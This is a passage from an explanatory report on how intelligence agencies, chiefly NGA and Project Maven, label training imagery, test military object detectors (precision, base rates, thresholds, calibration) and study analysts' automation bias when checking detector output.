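Merging types makes sense when experts agree that the objects are tanks but repeatedly disagree about whether they are T-72s or T-90s, and the images are not sharp enough to settle it. The agency then gives up on identifying the tank model from those images. It should still keep each expert's original answer, because a sharper image of the same place may later show who was right.

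### Who does the labelling

NGA buys much of its labelling from contractors. On 30 September 2024 it invited bids for a contract called Sequoia, with a ceiling of $708 million over up to seven years. NGA (2024) called it the agency's largest labelling effort to date. For comparison, Defense One's *NGA deepens push into AI with country's largest data-labeling effort* cites an estimate that the world spent $800 million on data labelling two years earlier.

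NGA awarded the contract on 25 September 2025 to Enabled Intelligence, a company in Falls Church, Virginia, founded in 2020, according to NGA's *Contract Announcements*. Enabled Intelligence beat its larger rival Scale AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Scale AI Loses to Smaller Startup in Bid for US Intel Work* (2025). Scale AI had held a one-year, $24 million contract for Maven's labels since July 2024. In August 2026 Enabled Intelligence and the AI company Seekr became partners to expand the work for NGA, according to *Enabled Intelligence, Seekr Expand AI Data Labeling for NGA* (Edwards, 2026). By October Enabled Intelligence had 150 employees in Virginia, Newsroom America reported.

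The $708 million is a maximum, and NGA may spend much less. Spread evenly over seven years, it would be about $101 million a year, roughly four times the value of Scale AI's contract. But Sequoia also covers text-processing models and the automation of office work, so dividing the total by the number of boxes would not give the price of a label.

NGA also says it wants to get better at making labels from the structured observations its analysts already record. These are database entries of what analysts see, each tied to a place and a time. Trajectory Magazine's *NGA Seeks to Achieve Object Contextualization* quotes an NGA official who said that most of this work was manual and that analysts spent 10 per cent of each week just collecting data.

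Reusing analysts' entries as training labels is attractive because the agency has already paid experts to identify the objects, but converting the entries is difficult. An entry such as "five T-72s, north side of the depot" gives a count and a location, but a detector needs a box around each tank, so a person or a program has to find the five tanks in the image and draw the boxes. The entry also covers only what the analyst needed to record. If the analyst was counting tanks and ignored the fuel trucks beside them, training would treat the fuel trucks as background. NGA would have to know what each analyst was looking for before it could safely use the rest of the picture.

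NGA's announcements give neither a price per label nor an error rate, so any comparison of analysts and contractors as labellers has to rest on what each group is good at. Using contractors saves analysts' time. At an assumed five minutes an image, one pass through the 150,000 images in Maven's first training sets would take 12,500 hours, or about seven years of one person's work. Contractors can also follow one guide all day, which probably makes their boxes more consistent than those an analyst draws between other tasks.

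Analysts are more likely than contractors to know what the object is. A contractor who can't tell a launcher from a pipe carrier will produce the wrong label quickly and consistently, and a second contractor with the same training may confirm it. For a rare weapon, these errors could spoil most of the examples an agency has. Some contractors employ former analysts, so the labeller's knowledge matters more than who employs them.

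A sensible arrangement is for contractors to draw the boxes and name the common objects, while analysts name the difficult ones and check a sample of the rest. The xView team came close to this by using professional analysts for checks. The sample size should depend on the type of object. Parked airliners need little expert time, whereas an expert should probably look at every label of a new launcher.

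### What makes a list go out of date

A list and its labels can go out of date for several reasons, and each calls for a different repair.

When a new variant appears, an expert has to decide whether it belongs to an existing type. If it does, the list stays the same and labellers add pictures of it. If it needs its own type, someone also has to recheck the old images, where it may already be labelled as another type.

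Camouflage changes what is visible in a picture but not the definition of the object. Pictures of launchers under nets are useful if the outline or shadow still shows. If only a shapeless mound is visible, adding more such pictures will mostly train the detector to mark mounds.

Decoys are harder to label, because an army can put out an inflatable launcher that is meant to look real from above. If the decoys have a visible flaw, "decoy" can be a separate type. If they don't, labelling some objects "launcher" and others "decoy" gives the network contradictory labels for objects that look the same. It is better to label both real launchers and decoys "launcher or decoy" and have the analyst separate them using other evidence, such as whether the object ever moves.

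A new theatre brings new backgrounds and new look-alikes even when the enemy's equipment stays the same. Liezenga and colleagues tested detectors on footage from drones over a French military site and from ground level near Kongsberg in Norway, part of it in snow. The detectors had not been trained on any of this footage. They only had to find people and vehicles, but the best still reached an average precision of just under 30 per cent. Retraining on the Chinese city pictures improved every family of detector on the French drone footage, which was also shot from above, but made them worse on the Norwegian footage. An agency that adapts a detector to a new theatre therefore can't assume that it will still work in the previous one.

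Labellers may have to start almost from scratch with a new sensor. In a radar image, a truck can be a handful of bright spots with no visible wheels or cab, so a network trained on ordinary photographs will recognise little in it. Labellers can sometimes copy boxes to the radar image from a photograph taken at nearly the same time, provided the truck has not moved.

Agencies don't have to relabel everything after each of these changes. *A survey of active learning algorithms for supervised remote sensing image classification* (2021) reviews methods in which software selects the examples whose classification is least certain and a person labels them. The aim is to train a classifier as well with a small, well-chosen set as with a larger random one. *Recent Advances in Domain Adaptation for the Classification of Remote Sensing Data* (2021) applies the same approach to adapting a classifier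 to new places, and also covers ways of showing the user images that may contain an entirely new type of object. These help because software that selects only uncertain examples will not select an object that it confidently misclassifies.

### From a correction to a new detector

Analysts who use a detector every day notice its mistakes in the course of their work. Using those mistakes to improve the detector takes several steps, and different people are responsible for each.

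When an analyst rejects a "launcher" mark on a pipe carrier, for example, the software has to save the image, the box, the score and the analyst's answer, preferably with a reason. An expert then checks the correction against the labelling guide, because analysts make mistakes too. If people keep disagreeing about pipe carriers, the expert adds a rule. Engineers put some of the corrected images into the training set and keep others for testing. They retrain the detector and test it on the new images and the old ones, to see whether it handles pipe carriers better and whether it has got worse at anything else. The analyst benefits only after someone approves the new version.

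The process often fails at the start because nobody collects the corrections. An analyst in a hurry ignores a false mark and writes the report. NGA's aim of increasing analyst feedback to its models suggests that it gets less than it would like. The feedback that does arrive is likely to be skewed towards false alarms, because rejecting one may take a single click, whereas reporting a miss requires the analyst to notice an object with no box and then draw one. If engineers retrain mostly on rejected marks, the detector may raise fewer false alarms but miss more launchers.

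Secrecy can prevent a saved correction from reaching developers. Pierson writes that classification rules routinely keep them from the data they need for retraining, and that moving data between networks slows the work. NGA's Unclassified Data Lake, a shared store where people from government, industry and universities can train models, is a partial remedy. According to NGA (2025), it held 1.4 million images from commercial satellites and other sources and had more than 200 users. It helps with anything a commercial satellite can photograph, but not with a mistake that appears only in images from a secret sensor.

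The last obstacle is getting changes approved. Pierson complains that acquisition rules treat a detector like ordinary software and freeze it at the version officials approved. Pierson proposes authorising retraining, updating and monitoring from the start, so that each change doesn't need a separate review.

Reviewing every version is more justified than this complaint suggests, because a retrained detector is in effect a new product, and the losses on the Norwegian footage show that retraining can make a detector worse. But a review that takes a year also does harm if the enemy repaints its launchers in the meantime. Officials could reasonably compromise by approving a fixed set of tests and letting engineers release any version that passes them. NGA's accreditation pilot, which aims to standardise how models are evaluated, might eventually make that easier. The tests would also need regular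 additions, because otherwise a detector could pass by finding last year's launchers and still miss the repainted ones.

### Detectors that take a description or a few pictures

Some newer detectors have no fixed list of objects. The analyst types "missile launcher", or draws boxes around a few launchers in other images, and the software looks for matches. Breaking Defense reported in 2023 that Maven's director, Rachel Martin, said NGA wanted, in the long term, combined language and vision models that would let people query images.

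In a typical design, one part of the software converts each region of an image into a long list of numbers, and another converts the typed phrase into a list of the same length. Training on pictures with matching text adjusts both parts until a region and a phrase that describes it produce similar numbers. To search, the software compares the phrase's list, p, with each region's list, q, for instance by their cosine similarity:

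similarity = (q · p) ÷ (|q| × |p|)

The result is 1 if the two lists point in exactly the same direction, and the software marks the regions with the highest values. If the analyst supplies example pictures instead of a phrase, the software converts each boxed example into a list of numbers and uses the average of those lists for the comparison. No retraining is needed, so an analyst could in principle add a type during the working day.

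Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Open Vocabulary*, show how much a detector's results depend on what the analyst is looking for. They trained one detector on overhead images with more than 1,600 types of object and prompted it with text, with 32 example pictures, or with both. The scores are average precision, in per cent, where a box is correct if it overlaps the label by at least half.

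| What the detector had to find | Text | 32 examples | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common types from a dataset like its training data | 81.3 | 76.2 | 83.6 |
| Military vehicles, unfamiliar dataset | 1.0 | 22.0 | 19.5 |
| Military aircraft, unfamiliar dataset | 4.6 | 11.2 | 6.7 |
| Ships, unfamiliar dataset | 8.0 | 14.7 | 7.0 |

Text prompts worked well for common types and hardly at all for military ones. Two other text-prompted detectors did little better, scoring between 3.7 and 10.4 on the three unfamiliar datasets. This is probably because the networks had been trained on few pictures labelled with such specific names. Example pictures avoid this problem, and adding text to them made the military results worse. But even a score of 22 per cent is far too low for an analyst to leave the detector to search a country on its own.

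A handful of examples seems to give most of the benefit. On the common types, Yang and colleagues' detector scored 65.5 with one example, 73.6 with four and 76.4 with eight, and then stopped improving. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SetOPD*, found something similar across 11 overhead datasets, where one example gave 94 per cent of the score from five. With five examples and text together, their detector reached 55.6 per cent on a stricter measure, against 53.9 for text alone and 53.6 for examples alone. They kept four of the datasets out of training but used the same list of 153 types for training and testing, so their results are better evidence about familiar types in new pictures than about a weapon nobody has labelled before.

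Refael and colleagues, at Google, combined a text search with the analyst's corrections. A text-prompted detector first collects candidates. The software then picks about 30 borderline candidates that differ from one another, the analyst answers yes or no to each, and a small classifier learns from the answers. This takes about a minute per object type on an ordinary processor. Average precision rose from 31.8 to 54.0 per cent on one public dataset and from 29.4 to 53.2 per cent on another.

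The averages hide some bad failures. Of the 36 types in the two datasets, 28 improved, some by a lot, such as container cranes, which rose from 3 to 95 per cent. Six got worse, and tennis courts in one dataset fell from 77 per cent to 1. For airports and train stations, the text search found no candidates, so the user had nothing to correct. The search could easily fail in the same way on a secret launcher with an unfamiliar name. All 36 types were civilian or very general, such as "ship" and "large vehicle".

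Chatbot-style models that can interpret images have not solved the problem either. Lai and colleagues tested 52 models on their military images without further training. The results were only moderate, and locating objects was one of the models' weaknesses. One of the ready-made detectors that Liezenga and colleagues tested took text prompts and was among the better performers, but they still concluded that training on military images was crucial. Pierson's claim that newer models have already reduced the need for large, purpose-made sets of labels therefore looks right for airliners and storage tanks but premature for launchers.

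Even so, these tools give analysts a new way to influence the list. An analyst with three pictures of a new launcher can use them to search the archive the same day, without waiting for a labelling contract. Most of the results may be wrong, but a few more real launchers among them would help the experts define the object and give the labellers examples to work with. Until someone has also labelled a set of test images, the analyst will not know how many launchers the search missed, and an empty result should not count as evidence that there are none.

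## Testing a detector before analysts use it

A detector's hits, misses and false alarms are easy to count on labelled images. Choosing images that resemble the ones analysts will search is harder, and so is interpreting the results, because a detector can score well in a test and still give an analyst mostly false alarms.

### Choosing the test images

Engineers keep the test images out of training because a network can memorise the images it trained on. It is safer to hold out whole sites and whole periods than a random tenth of the tiles. Tiles cut from one satellite image share the same light and haze, and often the same vehicles, so a random split puts near-copies of the training tiles into the test. Separate images can also be too similar. If a launcher stood on the same pad in January and February, and the January image went into training, the network may recognise the pad in the February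 image.

Engineers can also spoil a test set by using it too often. They usually train many versions of a detector and keep the best. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), The Economist's review of Manson's book, reports that in 2021 and 2022 Maven's developers cut more than 1,500 algorithms to about two dozen for use in Ukraine, but does not describe how they chose. Suppose that 1,500 detectors would each find 80 per cent of launchers in the long run, and that engineers test each one on 100 launchers. If the misses are random, the luckiest detector will probably find about 92, and its score will fall to around 80 per cent on new images. Engineers should therefore choose between versions on one set of images and test the chosen version on another.

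The people who label the test images should not see the detector's marks. Labellers who start from the marks tend to confirm them and overlook the launchers that the detector missed. If there are 100 launchers and the detector marks 90, but the labellers find only four of the other ten, the measured recall will be 90 ÷ 94, or 96 per cent, instead of the true 90 per cent.

A test also needs enough launchers. If a detector finds 90 out of 100, its long-run recall probably lies between about 83 and 94 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval). If it finds 9 out of 10, the range is about 60 to 98 per cent. Small samples are a serious problem for a new weapon, because labellers may have only a handful of pictures and the engineers need most of them for training.

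### Splitting the results by condition

An experimental US Air Force target-recognition program was trained on data from a sensor that looked for a single surface-to-surface missile at a slant. On data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead, it was right only about 25 per cent of the time. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (2021) reports the result, citing Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence official. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so it is unclear which change lowered the accuracy. Engineers would have to vary them one at a time to find out.

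A change of background can do similar harm. The Economist's review reports that the success rate of Maven models fell from 70 per cent in Afghanistan to 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty ground. An average of 50 per cent would have understated the models' performance in Afghanistan and overstated it in the Philippines.

Engineers should report results separately by object type, sensor, terrain, weather and season. A detector that finds 90 of 100 launchers may have found 88 of the 90 on bare ground and only 2 of the 10 in snow. An analyst who works on a northern country in winter needs the result for snow, even though ten launchers are too few to measure it well. Engineers should break down false alarms in the same way, since a port full of cranes will probably produce more of them than a desert.

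Engineers cannot test a detector on every combination of object, sensor and conditions. Five types of object, three sensors, four terrains, three kinds of weather and four seasons make 720 combinations, and 50 examples of each would require 36,000 labelled objects. In a practical test, engineers cover the combinations that analysts are most likely to meet and list the ones they did not test.

### Why one accuracy figure misleads

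Suppose an analyst is searching 10,000 image tiles for missile launchers. One hundred of the tiles hold one launcher each and the other 9,900 hold none. The detector finds 90 per cent of the launchers and wrongly marks 5 per cent of the empty tiles.

| | 100 tiles with a launcher | 9,900 tiles without one |
|---|---|---|
| **Marked** | 90 hits | 495 false alarms |
| **Unmarked** | 10 misses | 9,405 correctly left unmarked |

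The detector makes 585 marks, of which 90 are right, so its precision is about 15 per cent and about 17 of every 20 marks the analyst opens will be wrong. This is because there are 99 times as many empty tiles as tiles with launchers, not because the detector is especially bad at telling launchers from other things. Even a small error rate on the empty tiles produces more marks than the launchers do.

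"Accuracy" in the strict sense is the share of all tiles that the detector gets right. Here it is (90 + 9,405) ÷ 10,000, or 95 per cent. Software that never marked anything would be useless, but it would score higher than this detector, at 99 per cent, because it would get all 9,900 empty tiles right.

Agencies do set requirements in this form. NGA's March 2026 request for mapping software, as Defence Blog described it, had accuracy targets of 90 and 99 per cent. A single accuracy figure does less harm in mapping, because buildings and roads are common. Launchers are rare, so software that never reported one could meet both targets in a contract for a launcher detector.

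Precision gets much worse as the object becomes rarer. If only 10 of the 10,000 tiles hold a launcher, the same detector finds 9 of them and wrongly marks about 500 of the 9,990 empty tiles. Its precision falls to about 2 per cent, although nothing about the detector has changed. The general formula is:

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

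The base rate is the share of tiles that hold a launcher, and the false-alarm rate is the share of empty tiles that the detector marks. To reach a precision of 50 per cent with 10 launchers, the detector must raise no more than 9 false alarms in 9,990 empty tiles, so its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5 per cent to about 0.09 per cent.

Test sets usually contain a much higher proportion of launchers than real imagery does, because engineers need enough of them to measure recall. In a test with 500 launcher tiles and 500 empty ones, this detector would make 450 hits and 25 false alarms, for a precision of 95 per cent. A vendor could truthfully advertise that figure, but an analyst who bought the detector would still find that 85 per cent of its marks were wrong. Engineers can correct for this by putting the expected base rate into the formula, although in a real search that rate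 is an estimate.

The little evidence from Maven points to a higher false-alarm rate than the 5 per cent in the invented example. The Economist's review reports that Maven was still making ten incorrect detections per square kilometre long after the US began using it in Ukraine. If each tile in the example is 500 metres across, its detector raises about one false alarm for every five square kilometres, a fiftieth of Maven's rate. The comparison is rough, since Maven looks for many types of object at once. Still, false alarms per square kilometre are a useful measure, because an analyst can multiply them by the area to be searched.

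### Moving the threshold

The 90 hits and 495 false alarms depend on a threshold, which is 0.5 in this example. The table shows how these counts might change if someone moved the threshold without changing the network.

| Threshold | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 98 | 2 | 1,980 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 90 | 10 | 495 | 15% |
| 0.8 | 70 | 30 | 99 | 41% |
| 0.95 | 40 | 60 | 10 | 80% |

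Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.95 removes nearly all the false alarms, but it also hides from the analyst 50 launchers that the detector had found at 0.5.

Lowering the threshold finds more launchers, but with more false alarms for each one gained. Going from 0.95 to 0.8 adds about 3 false alarms for each extra launcher, going from 0.8 to 0.5 adds about 20, and going from 0.5 to 0.2 adds about 186. How far to lower it depends on how serious a miss would be and how many marks people can examine. A flood of false alarms also changes how carefully they check. An agency looking for any sign of a missile force leaving its bases might accept 186 false alarms for one more launcher, but an agency updating a routine count of trucks would not.

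Engineers can choose the threshold from test results, for instance by taking the highest one at which the detector still finds 90 per cent of the launchers. They should do this separately for each type of object and for conditions that differ a lot. If snow lowers the scores of real launchers, a detector with a threshold chosen on summer images will miss more of them in winter. Two detectors are easier to compare when engineers set both to the same recall and count the false alarms, since otherwise one may look better only because of its threshold.

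### When a confidence score is a probability

Confidence scores are calibrated when they can be read as probabilities, so that about nine in ten marks scored 0.9 are correct. To check this, engineers group the marks from a test by score and calculate the share of each group that is correct. The 585 marks in the example divide as follows.

| Score | Marks | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 416 | 20 | 5% |
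| 0.8 to 0.95 | 119 | 30 | 25% |
| Above 0.95 | 50 | 40 | 80% |

These scores are useful for ranking, because higher-scoring marks are right more often, but they are badly wrong as probabilities. An analyst who read a score of 0.9 as a probability would expect nine launchers in ten marks and find two or three. Simpson described a similar gap in the Air Force program, which was right about a quarter of the time and "confident that it was right 90 percent of the time". He found this overconfidence more worrying than the low accuracy, and blamed the training data.

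Engineers can often correct the scores without retraining the network. The simplest method is to replace each score with the share of marks in its group that were right. For example, if a quarter of the marks in the 0.9 group were right, their new score is 0.25. The engineers then check the new scores on other labelled images. The correction makes the scores better reflect how often the marks are right, but it leaves the order of the groups unchanged, so the detector finds no more launchers than before.

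A corrected score stops being correct when launchers become rarer. In the example, 40 per cent of launcher tiles score above 0.95, against about 0.1 per cent of empty tiles. A score that high is therefore about 400 times as likely for a tile with a launcher as for one without, and it multiplies the odds of a launcher by 400:

odds after the score = odds before the score × 400

With 100 launchers in 10,000 tiles, the odds that a tile contains a launcher are 1 to 99 before the detector flags it and about 4 to 1 after, or the 80 per cent in the table. With 10 launchers, the odds rise from 1 to 999 to about 0.4 to 1, or 29 per cent. Engineers can make this adjustment with a calculator if they have a reasonable estimate of the base rate. They can't do the same for snow, camouflage or a new sensor, because those conditions change the factor of 400, and finding the new factor takes new labelled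 images.

Calibration alone doesn't make a detector useful. Software that gave every tile in the example a score of 0.01 would be perfectly calibrated, because 1 per cent of the tiles hold a launcher, but it wouldn't help anyone find them. In 2026 NGA asked for mapping software with confidence metrics to guide analysts as they validate and correct the output, according to Defence Blog. These metrics will guide analysts well only if vendors also have to show how often the output was right at each level of confidence.

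### The 60 and 84 per cent figures for Maven

The most widely repeated test result for Maven is that it identifies objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Katrina Manson reported these figures for Bloomberg in February 2024. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) reproduces the opening of her report, which describes a 2020 exercise at Fort Liberty in North Carolina. A program scanned satellite images and picked out a decommissioned tank, and soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps confirmed the choice before the system sent a message to a rocket launcher.

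*U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of the Bloomberg report by the education company DeepLearning.AI, says that the task was to identify objects and that the human analysts worked with the 18th Airborne Corps. It also says that Maven was trained mostly on data from deserts and that its success rate dropped elsewhere. A March 2026 Air Force Times article by Katie Livingstone, which also credits Bloomberg, puts the rate below 30 per cent in adverse conditions such as bad weather or poor visibility. Snow was one such condition, and The Economist's review also reports that the algorithms struggled with snow in Ukraine.

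The accounts do not define the 60 per cent figure for Maven. It could be recall, the share of real objects that Maven found, in which case Maven might also have raised any number of false alarms. It could be precision, the share of Maven's marks that were right, in which case Maven might have missed most of the objects. It could also be the share of objects that Maven named correctly after someone had already located them. The accounts also omit the number of images and the threshold, and none establishes that analysts and Maven worked on the same images. The figures are reasonable evidence that analysts did clearly better than Maven at some identification task before 2024, but they are poor evidence of how much better, and they are too old to describe current models.

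People began to read the figures differently after the United States attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. On the first day, a missile struck a school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed at least 168 people. Members of Congress asked whether Maven had helped choose the target, and journalists looked for evidence of its accuracy. Livingstone reported the old figures in the present tense, though she attributed the result in bad conditions to the 2024 report. Developments Today's *A Strike That Changed the Debate*, which names Defense News as its source, then presented 60 per cent as Maven's "overall targeting accuracy in the Iran campaign" and concluded that about two in five of Maven's targets contained serious errors.

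That is wrong for several reasons. The tests took place at least two years before the war, and they measured only the identification of objects. Choosing a target also involves deciding what a building is used for and whether an attack would be lawful. Nor would a recall of 60 per cent mean that 40 per cent of the marks were wrong. The mistake was avoidable. Tech Brew's *The automated war machine goes into hyperdrive* is also about Iran and uses the same figures, but it dates them to US military testing as of 2024.

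The figures probably have little to do with the school either. According to Livingstone's article, people briefed on preliminary findings told CNN that US Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated intelligence that did not show the school. A detector with perfect recall for military vehicles would not have corrected the outdated intelligence.

### NGA's claim to match human analysts

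NGA says on its AI web page that Maven "has already successfully aided" military commands with several objectives, including improving the accuracy of its models "to meet or exceed human detection, classification, and tracking performance". It is unclear whether the models have reached human performance or are only getting closer. The Economist treated it as an aim in *Model major-general*, and judged that Maven was "not there yet" because it struggled with difficult cases such as partly hidden weapons.

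NGA's later public figures mostly concern speed. In May 2025 Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then the agency's director, said that the delay in running its models had fallen by 80 per cent in a year. He said the best way to measure a year's progress "is to measure how quickly you're running inference", which means running images through the trained network. His speech (Whitworth 2025, *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*) includes no recall or precision figures for any detector.

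NGA's deputy director, Brett Markham, told Congress in March 2026 that military commands had reported that Maven cut the time needed to detect an object of interest by as much as 80 per cent in some cases (Markham, 2026, *National Security Space Programs*). That is the best result, not the average, and his testimony does not cover whether people using Maven also missed fewer objects. Markham also reported that Maven was producing millions of detections, but without a precision figure, nobody can tell how many were useful.

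Manson's book gives a more direct comparison. Just before a drone strike, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view. When the team later ran Maven on the same video, it detected the man in less than a second. The difference could have saved a life, but the team picked this video because a person had been slow. A fair test would also include videos in which the person was quick, and videos with no shepherd, to see how often Maven marked a rock as a person. The Modern War Institute (2026), a research centre at West Point, is more cautious than NGA. It says algorithms can exceed people at finding patterns at scale, "but not necessarily in accuracy".

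To support its claim, NGA would have to test analysts and detectors on the same unseen images with the same time limits, and publish the misses and false alarms of both. It has an understandable reason not to release all of this, because a table of recall by terrain and season would show an enemy where and when its launchers would be hardest to detect. But NGA could describe its test method, or give results for civilian objects, without revealing much. The claim may well be true for common vehicles on open ground in clear weather, but no published test supports it as a general statement.

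### NGA's accreditation scheme

On 30 August 2024 Whitworth announced the Accreditation of GEOINT AI Models (AGAIM), an NGA pilot scheme for approving computer-vision models, which include detectors. His main concern was positive identification, meaning certainty about what an object is before anyone acts on it. He told reporters that a mistake could force the country to apologise, according to DefenseScoop's *NGA launches new pilot program to standardize computer vision model accreditation* (2024). Breaking Defense's *NGA slates $700M for AI data labeling; launches standard model push* reports that he hoped the rest of the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies would follow.

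AGAIM assesses "the methodology and robustness of a program's model development and test procedures", according to an NGA press release (2024). Reviewers therefore examine how a team built and tested its model, and a pass is not the same as a published score. Whitworth also wanted everyone to use the same standards for accuracy, precision, locational error and telling combatants from non-combatants, according to GovCIO's *NGA Goes Big on Data Labeling Amid AI Development*. Locational error is the distance between an object's reported and actual positions. If a detector finds every launcher but places each one 50 metres away, analysts can still use it to count launchers, but it would be dangerous to use those positions for a strike.

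By May 2025 NGA had drawn up criteria for a model card, a document that typically describes a model's purpose, training data and test results. It had also accredited two models, one that Maven uses and one from another intelligence agency or partner. Whitworth did not name them or give their results. For a launcher detector, a useful card would include recall and false-alarm rates for each tested condition, the base rate in the test images and a list of untested conditions.

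In spring 2026 NGA opened the scheme to companies through an accreditation campaign that ran until 21 July, according to SpaceWatch.Global's *GEOINT 2026* (2026). The process takes 90 days, and companies that pass could have an advantage in winning government contracts, according to SpaceNews' *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence*. Both articles appeared while the campaign was open, and its outcome does not seem to be public.

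A 90-day review, though quick for a government approval, is slow for some detectors. In the same 2025 speech, Whitworth described GAMBLER, an NGA tool that lets troops in the field train a new model in hours or days. If every such model needed its own 90-day review, most would be out of date before they passed. Approving the team's methods once would be faster, but good methods can still produce a poor detector from only a few pictures of the object. Someone would still have to test each new model on labelled images from where the troops intend to use it, and a unit that has just encountered an unfamiliar launcher may have none left over for testing.

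## Checking what the detector marks and what it leaves unmarked

In the launcher example, with the threshold at 0.5, the analyst receives 585 marked tiles and 9,415 unmarked ones. Checking a mark is usually quick, because the box shows where to look and the analyst only has to decide whether the object inside is a launcher. To confirm that an unmarked tile contains no launcher, the analyst has to search all of it, which is the work the detector was supposed to save. An analyst who skips the search because there is no box shows automation bias, which means accepting a machine's output in place of one's own search or judgement.

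People can miss an unmarked launcher because they never look at it, or because they look at it and take it for something else. Deza, Surana and Eckstein separated these errors by tracking people's eyes in *Assessment of Faster R-CNN in Man-Machine collaborative search*. Their 120 observers looked for small armed figures among unarmed ones in computer-generated scenes, with and without a real detector. The detector reduced people's false alarms but had no significant effect on how often they failed to look at an armed figure. Observers who were worse than the detector at finding the figures did not outperform it even when they could see its marks.

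### Letter search at Sandia

In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024) studied both kinds of check in five online experiments at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre. They analysed the answers of 1,435 people, who searched for letters instead of vehicles. Each person saw 120 cloudy grey images, each containing ten shapes. The target was a T with an exactly centred crossbar. The other shapes had off-centre crossbars and looked a little like an L. About 60 per cent of the images contained a T, and people clicked a button to say whether they had found one.

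In the first experiment, 37 people searched without help. They answered correctly on 80.2 per cent of the images and found about 74 per cent of the Ts.

The other experiments added blue boxes, which the instructions attributed to a machine learning algorithm that might not always be right. The researchers had actually placed the boxes themselves so that they could control every error. In some images a box marked an L and there was no T (a false alarm). In others there was a T but no box (a miss), or the box was on an L and the T was elsewhere.

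The second experiment varied how often this simulated detector was right. The three kinds of error were equally common, and the researchers analysed the answers of 208 people.

| Images the detector got right | People's average score | Score from always following the boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 87% | 67% |
| 60% | 88% | 73% |
| 70% | 91% | 80% |
| 80% | 93% | 87% |
| 90% | 96% | 93% |
| 95% | 97% | 97% |

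The last column, calculated from the number of errors in each version, gives the score a person would get by answering "present" whenever there is a box and "absent" whenever there isn't. This score is higher than the detector's because a box on the wrong letter still leads to the right answer if the image has a T somewhere else. People's overall scores rose with the detector's accuracy, but the amount they added to this score fell from 20 points with the worst detector to almost nothing with the best.

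Most of the detector errors that people failed to correct were misses. When the detector was right 50 per cent of the time, people rejected nearly every false alarm. They rejected a significantly smaller share when it was right 95 per cent of the time, but this measurement is rough because each person saw only two false alarms at that level. At every level of accuracy, they found less than 70 per cent of the Ts that the detector had missed or misplaced. When it was right 90 per cent of the time, they found only 52 per cent of the Ts it had missed.

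People without any boxes had therefore done better on Ts in general than people with boxes did on the Ts the detector missed. The difference is hard to blame on careless workers, because everyone in the second experiment held a qualification that Amazon's online job market gives for consistently good work, whereas people in the first did not need one. But recruiting better workers may also explain some of the rise from 80 to 87 per cent, which weakens one of the researchers' more hopeful conclusions, that even a detector that is right half the time improves performance.

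Afterwards, people estimated how accurate the detector had been. Among those who used the 50 per cent detector, people who overrated it had answered correctly on 67 per cent of the images it got wrong, compared with 85 per cent for those who estimated its accuracy correctly and 78.5 per cent for those who underrated it. Too much faith in the detector may have caused the errors, but the cause could equally run the other way, since someone who fails to notice a detector's mistakes will think it makes few.

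The third experiment, with 587 people, varied the mix of errors the detector made. People caught between 64 and 78 per cent of the errors when the detector made only false alarms, depending on its overall accuracy, and between 37 and 48 per cent when it made only misses. Their response times suggest that they failed to catch the two kinds of error for different reasons. People who accepted a false alarm had answered faster than those who rejected one, so they probably had not looked carefully inside the box. People who overlooked a missed T had spent about as long on the image as those who found it, so many of them had apparently searched for it without success.

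A detector's visible mistakes may also keep people alert. When a detector was right 90 per cent of the time and two-thirds of its errors were false alarms, people caught 89 per cent of the false alarms and 44 per cent of the misses. When two-thirds of the errors were misses instead, they caught 50 per cent of the false alarms and 26 per cent of the misses. The difference for misses was not statistically significant, so this is only weak evidence that extra false alarms help people find what the detector has missed.

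### What instructions changed

The fourth and fifth experiments, with 603 people between them, tested whether different instructions would make people check better. The instructions in the fourth said which images mattered most, and those in the fifth warned about the detector's errors. The table shows the share of the Ts missed by the detector that people found.

| Final instruction | 70% detector | 80% detector | 90% detector |
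|---|---|---|---|
| Classify every image correctly | 28% | 20% | 30% |
| Images with a T matter most | 28% | 29% | 35% |
| Images without a T matter most | 51% | 36% | 38% |
| Watch for any detector error | 35% | 35% | 41% |
| Watch for false alarms | 19% | 31% | 38% |
| Watch for misses | 30% | 31% | 32% |

The direct warning about misses helped little. People found more of the missed Ts when the instructions stressed judging images without a T correctly, probably because this led them to check that images without a box were really empty. They also spent longer on those images. But even in the best result in the table, people did not find about half of the missed Ts.

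Matzen and colleagues are inconsistent about whether a general warning to watch for any error helped with misses. They write in one place that it did not, but their comparison of the two experiments shows a significant improvement over the plain instruction in the first row. The warning also helped people reject false alarms. With the 80 per cent detector, for example, they rejected 64 per cent, up from 33 per cent. Specific warnings had no such benefit, perhaps because someone watching for one kind of error pays less attention to the rest of the task.

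These people also improved on the detector less than those in the second experiment did. Their average scores ranged from 80 to 86 per cent with the 70 per cent detector and from 91 to 94 per cent with the 90 per cent detector. Someone who always followed the boxes would have scored 80 per cent with the first detector and 93 per cent with the second.

These percentages don't apply directly to intelligence work. The participants were online workers who earned two dollars each and lost nothing by being wrong, whereas analysts have training and a reason to care. On the other hand, the researchers matched the images so that the missed Ts were no harder to see than the marked ones. A real detector is more likely to miss launchers that are blurred, shaded or half hidden, and people will find many of those hard to see too.

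### Rare targets and mammograms

Unmarked images also contained a target more often in the second experiment than in real searches. About 1 in 24 of the images without a box contained a T when the detector was 95 per cent accurate, and about 2 in 5 did when it was 50 per cent accurate. In the launcher example, only about 1 in 940 unmarked tiles contains a launcher (10 of 9,415).

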